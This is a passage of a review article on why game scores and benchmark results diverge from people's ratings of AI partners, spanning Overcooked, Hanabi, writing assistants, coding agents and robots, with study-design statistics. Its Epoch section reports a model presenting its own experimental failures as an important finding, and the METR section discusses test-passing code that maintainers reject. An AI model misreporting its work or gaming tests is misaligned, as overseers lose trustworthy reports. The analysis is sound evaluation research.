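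The size of the score difference probably matters too. PIP's reward was 28% higher than its nearest rival's. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the hidden-preference agent led by 18% in Many Orders and 15% in Counter Circuit, and people ranked it highest in both. Most of the mismatches between score and perceived quality involve small differences. The FCP agent led by only 5% in Distant Tomato, Jha and colleagues describe their agent's score as approaching E3T's, and in the target game the unpopular Ignorant agent scored only slightly more than Omit.

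There are at least two reasons to expect this pattern. First, small annoyances can decide which agent people prefer when scores are close. Second, people are likely to notice when one agent scores much higher, especially if the score is on the screen, as it was in the PIP experiment. They may then rate that agent higher on everything, including qualities that have little to do with the score.

How an agent earns its extra points may also matter. In Counter Circuit, the hidden-preference agent was better than its rivals at passing onions across the counter, which saves the person a long walk. In Many Orders, it collected an average of 5.6 soups per game from a middle pot that the other agents mostly ignored, even when the person was trying to use it. These gains came from supporting what the person was doing, so it makes sense that people liked them. If E3T earned its lead by keeping to an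 efficient route and letting people move aside, the same number of extra points would have felt quite different. Nobody has published an analysis of E3T's games that would show whether it did.

The restricted view in Burrito-PO might have helped score and ratings agree, because people can't be annoyed by mistakes they don't see. They may also have relied more on the score when judging a partner who was often off the screen. But colliding with a partner who suddenly comes into view could be more annoying than a collision the player sees coming. Running the same agents with full and restricted views would show whether the restricted view brought score and ratings closer together.

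In all these experiments, the researchers tested an agent they had developed, and people usually liked that agent best. A new agent that wins on both measures makes a more convincing paper, so published studies may show agreement more often than it occurs. The two cross-environment studies also share two authors. An independent experiment with E3T and CECP in the same kitchens would show whether one agent can now lead on both measures.

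## Assistants, coding agents and robots

Outside games, developers usually judge AI systems by a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored by a set method. Like a game score, a benchmark can leave out what a system is like to work with. It can also test something other than the job people want done, in which case developers need a better test, however users feel about the system. Language models that help people write or plan are the closest parallel to game partners, because the person and the model work together over several turns.

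### Why assistants answer instead of asking

Developers commonly train assistants on judgements of single replies. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue in *CollabLLM* that this discourages a model from asking what the user wants. A question rarely looks as helpful as an answer, even if it would improve every later answer.

A small invented example shows the problem. Suppose a request is ambiguous, and the model has a probability p of guessing correctly what the user means. A correct answer is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0. If the reward covers only the next reply, answering at once earns p on average and asking earns nothing, so the model should always guess. Over the whole conversation, the user gets the right answer either way but loses some time. Reading and correcting a wrong answer costs k, and replying to a question costs c:

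value of answering at once = 1 − (1 − p)k

value of asking first = 1 − c

Asking is better than guessing whenever c is less than (1 − p)k, where c is the time the user takes to answer, p is the probability that the model guesses right, and k is the time the user loses to a wrong draft. If the model guesses right half the time and a wrong draft wastes three minutes of the user's time, asking is better when the user can answer in less than 90 seconds. If the model guesses right 90% of the time, the limit drops to 18 seconds.

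Wu's group trained a model on an estimate of this longer-term value. For each possible reply, a second language model plays the user, with a goal in mind, and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward for the reply is the average value of the conversations that follow, where

value = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement

Task success measures how well the final result matches a reference solution. The middle term penalises the amount of text the user has to read and write, with λ setting how heavily. Another language model scores engagement between 0 and 1.

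In one test, a simulated user asked for a function to split a text file into words. The original model wrote one immediately, but also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user had not requested. The trained model asked about such choices first. A language model that scored single replies for helpfulness rated the immediate answer higher, but the longer-term reward was clearly higher for the questions.

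### What people made of the questions

To see whether people liked this, Wu and colleagues had 201 online workers write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three assistants. The assistants were the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the same model with instructions to ask follow-up questions, and CollabLLM, a version of the model trained on the longer-term reward. People rated the interaction from 1 to 10 every three turns, and rated both the document and the interaction at the end.

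The researchers report that people were 17.6% more satisfied with CollabLLM than with the original model and spent 10.4% less time. About 64% found CollabLLM highly engaging, compared with 43% for the original. Similar shares considered their document good or better (91% with CollabLLM and 89% with the original), but the share who considered it very good was 57% with CollabLLM and 39% with the original.

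The results for satisfaction, speed and quality agree here, but participants graded their own documents, and someone who enjoyed the conversation may have marked the result more generously. The independent measures of task success come from conversations with simulated users, so they can't show whether the most satisfied people also wrote the best documents. Participants also had to take at least eight turns, even if they were happy with the first draft. This requirement may have helped an assistant that had more questions to ask.

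Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of the other two assistants rose. Evaluating only the first replies would not have shown this.

Asking more questions doesn't reliably make an assistant better. People took about 6% longer with the model instructed to ask questions than with the original, judging by the reported time savings, and one person complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". CollabLLM also asked some unnecessary questions. Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM on a separate set of ambiguous and clear questions and counted how often it chose correctly between asking and answering.

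| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Answered when the question was clear |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16% | 90% |
| CollabLLM | 53% | 72% |

Whether this is an improvement depends on how often users are unclear. If asking a needless clarifying question is as bad as failing to ask a needed one, CollabLLM makes the right choice more often only when at least about a third of users' questions are ambiguous.

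An assistant must also decide what to do with a partner's suggestions. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) discusses a puzzle with four cards showing U, S, 8 and 9. Players must test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is to turn over U and 9. If a partner suggests turning over 8, a good collaborator should explain that the card is irrelevant because the rule allows anything behind an even number.

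Nath and Krishnaswamy prove that standard preference training generally doesn't produce the best policy for such situations, because it treats a suggestion as more text to respond to, not as something to check for its effect on the task. Their theorem covers task success, not whether people enjoy having their suggestions turned down. Training on ratings can encourage flattery, but at least some users don't want constant agreement. One participant in the CollabLLM study listed as a weakness of the original model that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

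### Similar results, different satisfaction

In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) recorded separate ratings of the result and the collaboration. Their system gives a person and an AI agent a shared workspace and a chat window, and either can act at any time. In the main study, 99 people completed 150 sessions with an agent that ran on the language model GPT-4o. There were 50 sessions for each of three tasks: planning a trip, analysing a table of data, and writing a research paper's "related work" section, which summarises earlier studies.

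| | Data analysis | Travel planning | Related work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the result (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Satisfaction with the collaboration (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 3.78 | 3.06 |
| Preferred to the result of an agent working alone | 74% | 86% | 66% |
| Share of the person's actions made directly in the workspace | 21% | 24% | 32% |

People were more satisfied with the collaboration on tasks where they also liked the result more, but three tasks are too few to establish a correlation, and the same people gave both ratings. The related-work sessions show why studies should ask about the collaboration and the result separately. People preferred the joint result to the autonomous agent's in about two-thirds of cases, yet their satisfaction with the collaboration averaged almost exactly the neutral point. Shao and colleagues explain that these users knew the subject and had firm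 views on how to organise the papers, so they often had to guide the agent step by step.

In data analysis, the agent wrote and ran most of the code while people mainly suggested further questions, and satisfaction was the highest of the three tasks. A similar division of labour made people uncomfortable in early Overcooked tests by Yu and colleagues, where a fast agent left them little to do. A likely reason for the difference is that people play a game for the sake of playing, but often want an analysis finished and don't mind who writes the code.

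A high completion rate can also hide extra effort by the human partner, as with the rigid Overcooked agents that people learned to work around. When a language model played the user, teams often failed to finish within the limit of 30 steps, and the GPT-4o agent delivered a travel plan in about 74% of these sessions. With real users, the completion rate was 100% for every task, which Shao's group attributes to people making sure the work got done. Yet the researchers found communication failures in 65% of the real sessions, such as the agent not telling the user what it was doing. Real users may also have had more time than the simulated ones, so effort probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

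A follow-up study comes closer to a controlled test because it kept the same agent and changed only the turn-taking. Professional travel planners and data analysts, 20 per task, used the normal system and a version in which the person and the agent had to alternate.

| | Strict turns | Either can act at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planning: result | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Travel planning: satisfaction | 3.55 | 3.95 |
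| Data analysis: result | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Data analysis: satisfaction | 3.55 | 4.25 |

The results were nearly the same, but people were noticeably more satisfied when they could step in whenever they liked. The difference in satisfaction was significant for travel planning (p = 0.012). In each task, 14 of 20 participants (70%) preferred the freer version. That split could easily be chance in a single task, but 28 of 40 across the two tasks would be unusual if people had no preference (p ≈ 0.02).

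This is a true parallel to the score–rating gap in games. An evaluator who saw only the finished plans and analyses would have had almost no reason to prefer either version. It isn't a Goodhart effect, since nobody optimised the agent between the two conditions. The related-work sessions also suggest a limit to the benefit of intervening. People acted directly in the workspace most often in the task they found least satisfying, so they may value being able to intervene but prefer not to have to.

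### Code that passes the tests

Coding benchmarks have an automatic measure that resembles a game score. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code, called a patch, and succeeds if the project's tests then pass. In the real project, a maintainer would read the proposed change, or pull request, and decide whether to merge it into the main code.

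The research organisation METR compared these two standards in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The AI-written patches came from five models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, working on 95 of the problems. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. If they would accept 34% of a model's patches, for instance, its adjusted score is 34/68 = 50%.

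Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the automatic tests. The size of this gap is uncertain, partly because METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 human patches, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. Across that range, an adjusted acceptance rate of one half would become between two-fifths and three-fifths, so the gap would still be large.

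Differences in taste between maintainers don't seem to explain the gap. METR also asked how far each patch had progressed towards being mergeable, and about 85% of the human patches were rated 80% or higher. Even when every patch rated that highly counted as a success, the models' success rates were roughly half their benchmark scores.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches help distinguish cases that resemble the games from cases where the tests were incomplete. Some patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, errors that more thorough tests would catch. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers have to read, understand and change that code for years, so its clarity matters to them much as a partner's legibility matters to a Hanabi player, but the tests don't measure it.

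The results for individual models show how the two standards can come apart:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 problems and Claude 4 Opus on 60, but the share that maintainers would merge hardly rose. Most of the improvement came from patches that had previously failed the tests and now failed only on code quality.
- Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed on 63, barely more than Claude 4 Opus, but its code quality was better.
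- GPT-5 passed on 61, about the same as those two models, but was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

This looks like what one would expect if developers had trained models to pass tests at the expense of readable code, but the models and their training differ, and METR did not examine how any developer trained them. Both the benchmark score and maintainers' acceptance also rose over the whole period. METR found weak evidence that acceptance rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the score, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR left out GPT-5, the only model that had not led the benchmark at its release.

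Tests can also reject good patches. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that a project's tests are sometimes too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change, not every valid solution. To see how common this was, METR included 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The tests had rejected a good patch for only one of those problems. That is reassuring, but 27 problems are too few to rule out a rate several times higher.

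The maintainers judged finished patches and never worked with the models. The models had a single attempt, whereas human developers normally revise their work after comments. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. A model that responded well to criticism might be a good partner despite a poor first attempt, but this study had no way to detect that. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how later models would do.

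### Grading finished work

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, evaluated six models in November 2026, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

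Epoch graded only the finished work, and nobody rated how clearly a model communicated or how well it took direction. The result shows that a model can lead a benchmark index and still produce work below an employer's standard, but it doesn't show which model people would rather have as a partner.

Two earlier models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% when graded by hand in the October round, although GPT-6 Astra was ahead on the index (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) describes that round, which had 11 tasks. If each task counted equally, moving from complete failure to complete success on one would change a model's average by nine points, so differences between models could depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

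Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. Asked to make a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 crammed in too much information, while a human designer produced a simple chart. In another task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A benchmark of easily graded questions could miss both errors. Such a benchmark mostly tests different work, so people can think poorly of a partner that scores well on it without contradicting the score.

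A Goodhart effect may also contribute to the mismatch. Hong and colleagues note that developers sometimes train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which they compare to teaching a student to the test. But the Epoch results can't show how much of the mismatch comes from such training and how much from benchmarks covering only tasks that are easy to mark.

The 65% average is the share of grading criteria the model met. It also doesn't mean the model could take over 65% of the work, since work that meets most of the criteria may still need a person to find and fix the rest. The Remote Labor Index uses an all-or-nothing standard. Evaluators compare an AI agent's work on a real freelance project, such as an animation or an architectural design, with a paid professional's, and count it as a success only if it is at least as good. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index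 first appeared, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for the later Claude Fable 5. This standard is closer to what a client wants from a finished product, but it doesn't measure how many questions, revisions and misunderstandings there would be along the way.

### Robots and shared control

With robots, a person can feel a loss of control directly. In shared control, a person steers a machine while a program adjusts its movements to help. The program has to infer the person's goal, and it commonly starts helping only after it has predicted that goal with fairly high confidence. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, developed a method that starts helping earlier. It keeps a probability for each possible goal and chooses movements that should help on average across all of them. If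 two cups stand side by side, for example, a robot arm can move towards both before the program has identified which one the person wants.

In the user study, people finished tasks faster and with less steering under the new method than under the common one. But their ratings were mixed, and they described a trade-off between speed and staying in control. This is closer to the gap in games than the coding and office benchmarks are, because the people who rated the system had also used it, and the faster version did the same job. Opinions were too divided to show that most people would give up speed for control.

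In other experiments, people were willing to hand over control. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) studied teams that divided up manufacturing tasks. The robot was better than people at deciding who should do what, and people preferred to let it decide. When people assigned the work themselves, they were more likely to take a disproportionate share if the team included a robot than if it was all human. They may have wanted to take part, as in the target-catching game, or may not have trusted the robot with the work.

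The two experiments differ in what the person gave up. A program that alters someone's steering interferes with each movement they make, and they may not be able to tell whether a movement was theirs. A robot that draws up a schedule still lets people decide how to do their own tasks. That could explain why people welcomed help with scheduling but were divided over help with steering, though the tasks and robots also differed in many other ways.

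A robot can move in a way that is easier to understand without slowing the team down. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, compared ways for a robot to move while working with a person. Purely functional motion reached the goal and avoided collisions, regardless of what an observer might infer. Legible motion made the robot's goal clear early, perhaps by curving away from the object it was not going to pick up. A curved path is longer, so it would score worse on a measure of the robot's own efficiency, but a person who knows where the robot is heading can start on their own part sooner. Collaboration went more smoothly with legible motion, while functional motion could harm both the team's efficiency and people's opinion of the collaboration. The robot's own efficiency therefore conflicted with how well it worked with a person, but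 the team's efficiency and people's opinions agreed.

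## Measuring the gap with human participants

To find out whether score and ratings disagree, an evaluator needs people to play with several agents under the same conditions, and needs enough of them to detect a small difference. Many doubts about the experiments so far come from decisions researchers made before anyone played, such as which agents to compare and how to pay participants.

### Setting up the study

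A study can't show how ratings change with score if all its agents score about the same. If it compares two agents that differ in nearly every respect, as SmartBot and Other-Play did, it can't show which difference people cared about. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* measured how a large pool of Hanabi agents behaved when playing with each other, then picked eight that covered a wide range of behavior, including one that moves at random. This selection suits a search for general patterns. To test whether one particular habit matters, it is better to compare two agents that differ only in that habit, like Ignorant and Omit in the target game.

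Trained agents also vary between random seeds, so people's reactions to an agent from one seed may reflect chance in its training. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, reduced this risk in an Overcooked experiment with 40 people by drawing agents from five seeds for each training method.

A human partner is a useful benchmark for AI partners. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, 94 Hanabi players rated on a six-point scale how cooperative each partner seemed. Human partners averaged 4.1, a rule-based agent 3.7 and a learned agent 2.4. The rule-based agent came fairly close to a human stranger. The learned agent had trained only with the rule-based one, so it was unlikely to suit people.

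The same experiment shows why researchers should hide a partner's identity until after the last rating. Participants didn't know during the games whether their partner was a person, but they found out before filling in the questionnaire. Some of the 0.4-point difference between the human partners and the rule-based agent could therefore reflect people's opinions of AI in general. Those opinions can't easily explain the much larger difference between the two agents, since participants knew that both were AI.

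Varying the order of the agents keeps practice from favoring whichever agent people meet later. In the 2021 Hanabi experiment, Siu and colleagues' statistical model estimated that scores were about five points higher in the second set of three games than in the first. If everyone had met SmartBot first, Other-Play would have gained those five points from practice alone. Balancing the order gives each agent the same benefit from practice, but it doesn't remove every effect of order. A mediocre agent may seem good after a bad one, and the bad one may leave people too annoyed to try hard in the next game. Researchers can check for this by comparing the agents again using only the first agent each person played with. This comparison has less data and more noise, but a previous partner can't have influenced it.

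Practice lets people learn the rules before their scores count. In the experiment with 241 people, participants watched a video, answered questions about pictures of the game and left the study if they got too many wrong. They then played four games with each of two agents, and the researchers discarded the first game with each. This keeps early confusion out of the averages. But zero-shot coordination is about that first encounter, so it makes sense to keep those games and analyse them separately.

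How participants are paid can affect both the score and the ratings. With a flat fee, as in the target game, people have less reason to try. Payment per point gives them more reason, but someone who earned little may rate the agent lower as a result. Ratings can follow results even without payment per point. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), people who won a game with an AI teammate rated their alignment with its moves 3.29 on average, where 3 was neutral, while those who lost or drew rated it 2.53. However, there were only 21 games, and the teammate may have played better in the ones that people won. To measure the effect of payment, researchers could pay a random half of participants a flat fee and the other half by the point, then check whether ratings follow the score more closely in the second group.

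The scores and the ratings should come from the same people and the same games. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) tested three Overcooked agents with 119 people recruited online. The researchers dropped the games of inactive players and the questionnaires of people who failed trap questions, which have an obvious right answer that careless respondents miss. Judging by the degrees of freedom in the statistical tests, this left about 86 people for the scores and 64 for the ratings. The researchers' own agent had the best results on both, so the mismatch probably made little difference here. But with a closer result, the scores and ratings could seem to disagree only because they came from different people.

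### What questionnaires can miss

Many questionnaires for AI partners borrow from the roboticist Guy Hoffman, who compiled items on fluency, the sense that two partners' actions mesh smoothly. Siu and colleagues took most of their statements from his work. So did *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), which asked people, among other things, whether they "had to carry the weight" for the team. Negative items like this one help catch people who give every item the same answer.

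The 94 Hanabi players filled in a 14-item scale of perceived cooperativity, which covered things such as whether the partner made its aims clear. Cronbach's alpha was between 0.92 and 0.95, and a statistical analysis found only one underlying dimension, so people seem to have answered mostly from a single overall impression. The average of the items measures that impression reliably, but it is a poor guide to whether people distrusted an agent or couldn't follow it.

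The same players filled in a second scale, on the feeling of being a team. Their answers to its three questions about the team as a whole were consistent with each other, with an alpha of about 0.9. Answers to the three about the person's own contribution were much less consistent, with an alpha of only 0.37 to 0.50. This weakness matters because having too little to do is one of the main complaints about AI partners. Researchers who care about that complaint would do better to count what the person did, such as soups delivered or targets caught, and ask directly whether it was enough.

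Kang and colleagues asked just one question after each game, about how smoothly the collaboration had gone. That is sensible when a game lasts 60 seconds and people play many, but it means researchers can't check the answer against related ones.

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures workload. People rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. Researchers usually treat a lower total as better, as they did in the test with 119 people. But some participants in the 2021 experiment reported a low workload because they had given up on their partner. To spot this, an evaluator can look at effort separately from frustration and check the game records for signs of disengagement. For example, a Hanabi player who gives fewer and fewer hints while hint tokens pile up has probably stopped trying.

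### Choices, complaints and game records

A forced choice between two agents is quick and repeatable. In the robot experiment on goal inference, participants chose their favourite robot after every nine trials, so the researchers could see whether preferences changed during the session. With only two options, though, people can't say they would rather have neither.

McKee and colleagues let the 301 participants in their third Coins study choose whether to play an extra round with their partner or alone. Participants learned about the extra round only after they had rated their partner, and the researchers carried out whatever each person chose. Because the choice affected their earnings, participants had less reason to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

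This method needs many participants, because each one gives a single yes or no. The answer also depends on how much someone can earn alone, since people will put up with a partner they dislike if solo play pays badly. An experimenter could use this to measure how much people value the agent's company, by offering each person a randomly chosen bonus for playing alone. The bonus at which half of them choose to leave is that value in cents, and it will be negative if people would pay to avoid the agent.

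None of these methods shows which moves caused the trouble. For the Hanabi experiment with 241 people, the researchers added a button labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable". They told participants that pressing it would not change the partner's behaviour, and gave no examples of questionable moves to avoid influencing them. The button links each complaint to a particular move, but it records only complaints, and some people will press it much more readily than others. Someone who has given up may stop pressing it. Seeing the button could also make people more critical, which researchers could check by leaving it out for half of the participants.

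Game records provide counts that don't depend on anyone's mood, such as collisions in Overcooked and steals in the target game. Kang and colleagues report collisions per delivery, which depends on the team's score as well as the agent's conduct. Suppose two agents play games of equal length. One collides with its partner four times while the team makes two deliveries, and the other collides six times while the team makes six. The second agent has half as many collisions per delivery but got in the way more often, which collisions per minute would show.

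Researchers also have to check whether people notice the differences they measure. *MAD-TN* (2019) describes a study in which Hoffman showed people a simulated human–robot team and compared several timing measures with how fluent the team seemed to them. Functional delay, the time between one partner finishing an action and the other starting, had the strongest link with perceived fluency. The person's idle time was also related to it, but the robot's idle time and the time both were working at once were not. People who take part may judge differently from people who watch. In *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers* (2023), participants tuned how a robot handed them objects, and the recorded timing improved, but the improvements had almost no correlation with how fluent people found the handovers (an absolute correlation of about 0.1).

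### Analysing repeated games

Six games by one person are not equivalent to one game each by six people, because some people are better players and some are more generous with their marks. A mixed-effects model allows for this. In its simplest form, it is

score = b₀ + b₁ × agent + b₂ × block + uᵢ + e

"Agent" is 0 for one agent and 1 for the other, so b₁ is the difference between them. "Block" is 0 for the first set of games and 1 for the second, so b₂ is the effect of practice. uᵢ is how far person i usually is above or below the average, and e is the luck of the individual game. The same model works for ratings.

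Without uᵢ, the analysis treats every game as new evidence. If three ratings by one person have a correlation of 0.6, for example, they contain only as much information about the average as

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.6) ≈ 1.4

ratings from different people. This matters most when comparing groups, such as experts and novices. When each person has played with both agents, their general level cancels out, but people may still differ in how well they get on with a particular agent. The model should then let b₁ vary from person to person too. Otherwise it will probably be too confident about the average difference.

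Asking many questions creates another problem. If two agents are really alike and a study tests eight independent questions at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Siu and colleagues used the Holm–Bonferroni correction for their eight final comparisons. It works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, and so on.
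3. Stop at the first one that is too large, and treat it and all the later ones as not significant.

They describe this correction only for the final comparisons, not for the twelve statements that people marked after each game. Applying it to the agent differences in those twelve leaves the result for comfort significant (p = 0.001), but not the result for teamwork (p = 0.011, above the limit of 0.05/11 ≈ 0.0045). The final comparisons are therefore better evidence of the preference for SmartBot. An alternative is to combine related questions into one score before looking at the data, as the researchers did with six items in the larger Hanabi experiment.

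### From choices to a scale

When people choose between pairs of agents, the Bradley–Terry model turns the choices into a scale. It gives each agent a utility U, which stands for how attractive people find it, and assumes that

ln(P / (1 − P)) = U(A) − U(B)

where P is the probability that someone chooses A over B. In the target game with few targets, 82% of people chose Omit over Ignorant, so the difference in utility is ln(0.82/0.18), or about 1.5. A difference of 0 means an even split. Mayer and colleagues also included a constant for any tendency to prefer whichever agent came first.

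The model predicts how Omit should fare against the other agents. Divide beat Ignorant in 76% of choices, a utility difference of about 1.15. Omit should therefore be about 0.36 ahead of Divide, and about 59% of people should choose Omit over Divide. The observed figure was 57%. Delay beat Ignorant in 79% of choices, so the same calculation predicts that 55% of people would choose Omit over Delay, but 77% did. This could mean that a single scale is too simple, perhaps because Delay's pauses looked worse next to an agent that behaved the same way without them. It could also be chance, since only about 29 people compared each pair. With so few, even Omit's 82% against Ignorant is compatible with a true figure from about 64% to 92%, or a utility difference from 0.6 to 2.5.

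### Showing that scores are equal

To claim that people prefer one of two agents with equal scores, a study has to show that people prefer one agent and that the agents' scores don't meaningfully differ. An ordinary significance test can't show the latter, because a study that is too small will also find no significant difference.

An equivalence test can show that the difference between two agents is too small to matter. Before collecting data, the researchers choose a margin, which is the largest difference they would consider unimportant, because anyone who has seen the results can find a margin wide enough to pass. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the agents and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one for each direction.

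The 2021 Hanabi experiment gives a rough idea of the numbers involved. For ten of the 29 participants, average scores with the two agents differed by at least 5.7 points per game. If the differences follow a bell curve centred near zero, their standard deviation is about 6 points. For an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the agents really are equal, the number of participants is roughly

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (standard deviation / margin)²

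The 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each test, and the 1.282 from the 80% chance of success.

| Margin, in points per game | Participants needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 309 |
| 2 | 78 |
| 3 | 35 |

These figures assume three games with each agent, as in the original experiment. More games per person would reduce the effect of luck on each average, so the test would need fewer people, but real differences between people set a minimum. If one agent is truly a point better, the test needs about 223 people instead of 78 with a margin of 2. With 29 people and the same margin, it would succeed only about one time in ten, even if the agents were exactly equal.

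Bayes factors can also provide evidence for no difference. Mayer and colleagues treat values below 1/3 as moderate evidence and values below 1/10 as strong. For the team scores of Omit and Ignorant with many targets, they report only a value below 1, which leans towards equality but isn't enough to establish it.

### Plotting score against rating

With more than two agents, a plot is easier to read than a list of tests. Each agent is a point, with its score on one axis and its rating or share of choices on the other. If the measures agree, the points rise from left to right. An agent is on the frontier if no other agent beats it on both measures, and only the choice among frontier agents involves a real trade-off.

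Mayer and colleagues plotted their five agents this way. With few targets, three were on the frontier: Ignorant had the highest team score, Bottom-Feeder was chosen most often, and Omit came second on both measures, ahead of Divide and Delay. With many targets, Omit also beat Ignorant on both, which seems to leave only Omit and Divide on the frontier. Ignorant, the least popular agent, was therefore a defensible choice with few targets for someone who cared only about score, but a mistake with many.

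A small difference can decide whether an agent is on the frontier. Bottom-Feeder was there because its share of choices was two percentage points higher than Omit's. To test how stable an agent's place is, researchers can randomly resample the original participants with replacement, recompute the frontier, repeat this a thousand times, and report how often each agent was on it. A rough calculation suggests that Bottom-Feeder would be on the frontier only about 60% of the time. Researchers should resample people rather than individual games, for the same reason that the mixed-effects model includes uᵢ.

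An agent's share of choices also depends on which other agents are in the study. Each of the four more popular agents faced Ignorant in about a quarter of its comparisons, which raised its share. Replacing Ignorant with a strong agent would have lowered all four shares. Bradley–Terry utilities depend less on which agents are included, as long as the model fits.

### Who plays, and for how long

Recruiting online makes it affordable to test hundreds of people, but some of them will rush. Trap questions and tests of the rules catch the worst cases, but they don't make casual participants representative of the people who will eventually use an agent. This matters when experience affects ratings, as it did with Other-Play.

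Showing that experts and novices react differently requires a large study. Comparing the average preferences of two equal halves of a sample gives twice the standard error of the overall average, so detecting a difference between them takes four times as many people as detecting an overall preference of the same size. Researchers should therefore recruit both groups deliberately, and they need a better measure of skill than self-description. Siu and colleagues point out that individual skill is hard to measure in Hanabi because a score depends on both players. Researchers could have everyone first play a few games with the same standard agent. Those scores would partly reflect how well each person suits that agent, but they would be comparable across participants.

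Most sessions are short. Participants spent one minute per game with agents from Kang's group and four minutes with each agent in the test with 119 people, and even the larger Hanabi experiment took at most about an hour and a half. Ratings could change considerably with longer play. Someone who plays with Other-Play for a month might learn what its colour hints usually mean and stop finding it confusing. An agent that takes over the kitchen might impress people on the first day but become tiresome by the tenth. In the CollabLLM experiment, ratings of the writing assistants diverged only after the sixth turn, so even a slightly longer session can matter.

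No published study appears to have followed people who played with the same game agent for weeks. Such a study is feasible, since researchers have tracked how fluent people found their work with industrial robots over as long as twelve weeks. A game study could invite the same people back for five sessions, for example, and compare how their ratings of each agent change between sessions. Some people will drop out, and those who dislike their partner will probably leave first. The average rating among those who remain could then rise even if nobody changed their mind, so researchers should report how many people dropped out with each agent. Dropping out also reveals people's preferences, and over several weeks it may be more informative than the questionnaire.

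## Predicting ratings without human participants

Human studies are too slow to run while an agent trains. In the Hanabi experiment with 241 people, each participant spent 30 to 90 minutes rating two agents, which produced about 60 ratings per agent. At that rate, rating one agent takes 15 to 45 hours of people's time, and rating 100 checkpoints from one training run would take 1,500 to 4,500 hours. Developers would therefore like a computer to predict the ratings. Researchers have tried measuring how an agent behaves with other AI agents and asking language models for a rating. They have also built programs that imitate human partners, but these predict the game score, not the rating.

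### Eight agents and 241 people

For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu and three colleagues from the 2021 experiment looked for measurable habits that make people like or dislike a Hanabi partner. They had a large pool of agents play 125 games in every pairing and calculated a set of metrics for each agent. People then played with eight of the agents:

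- RandomBot, which picks any legal move at random
- SmartBot and a second rule-based agent, HolmesBot
- Other-Play
- Any-Play, which trains in a similar way to fictitious co-play
- off-belief agents of levels 1, 2 and 4

Participants earned $5 plus $1 for each point of their average score, so they had a reason to care about it. After playing with an agent, they rated their agreement with six statements on seven-point scales. The statements covered good teamwork, understanding the agent's intentions, feeling understood, trust, predictability and the team's future performance. The researchers added the answers into a teamwork rating, which they describe as running from 0 to 35. They don't report checking that the six items form a single scale. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, by contrast, tested its questionnaires in three studies with 409 people.

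RandomBot got the lowest ratings, and the off-belief agents got some of the highest. The 2021 experiment had left open whether people can prefer a learned agent to a rule-based one, and these ratings showed that they can.

### The metrics and their correlations

The table shows each metric's correlation with the teamwork rating. An asterisk marks correlations that were not significant after correction for 18 tests.

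| Metric | What it measures | Without RandomBot | With RandomBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with people | Team score in the participant's own games | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Self-play | Average score with a copy of the agent | 0.17 | 0.45 |
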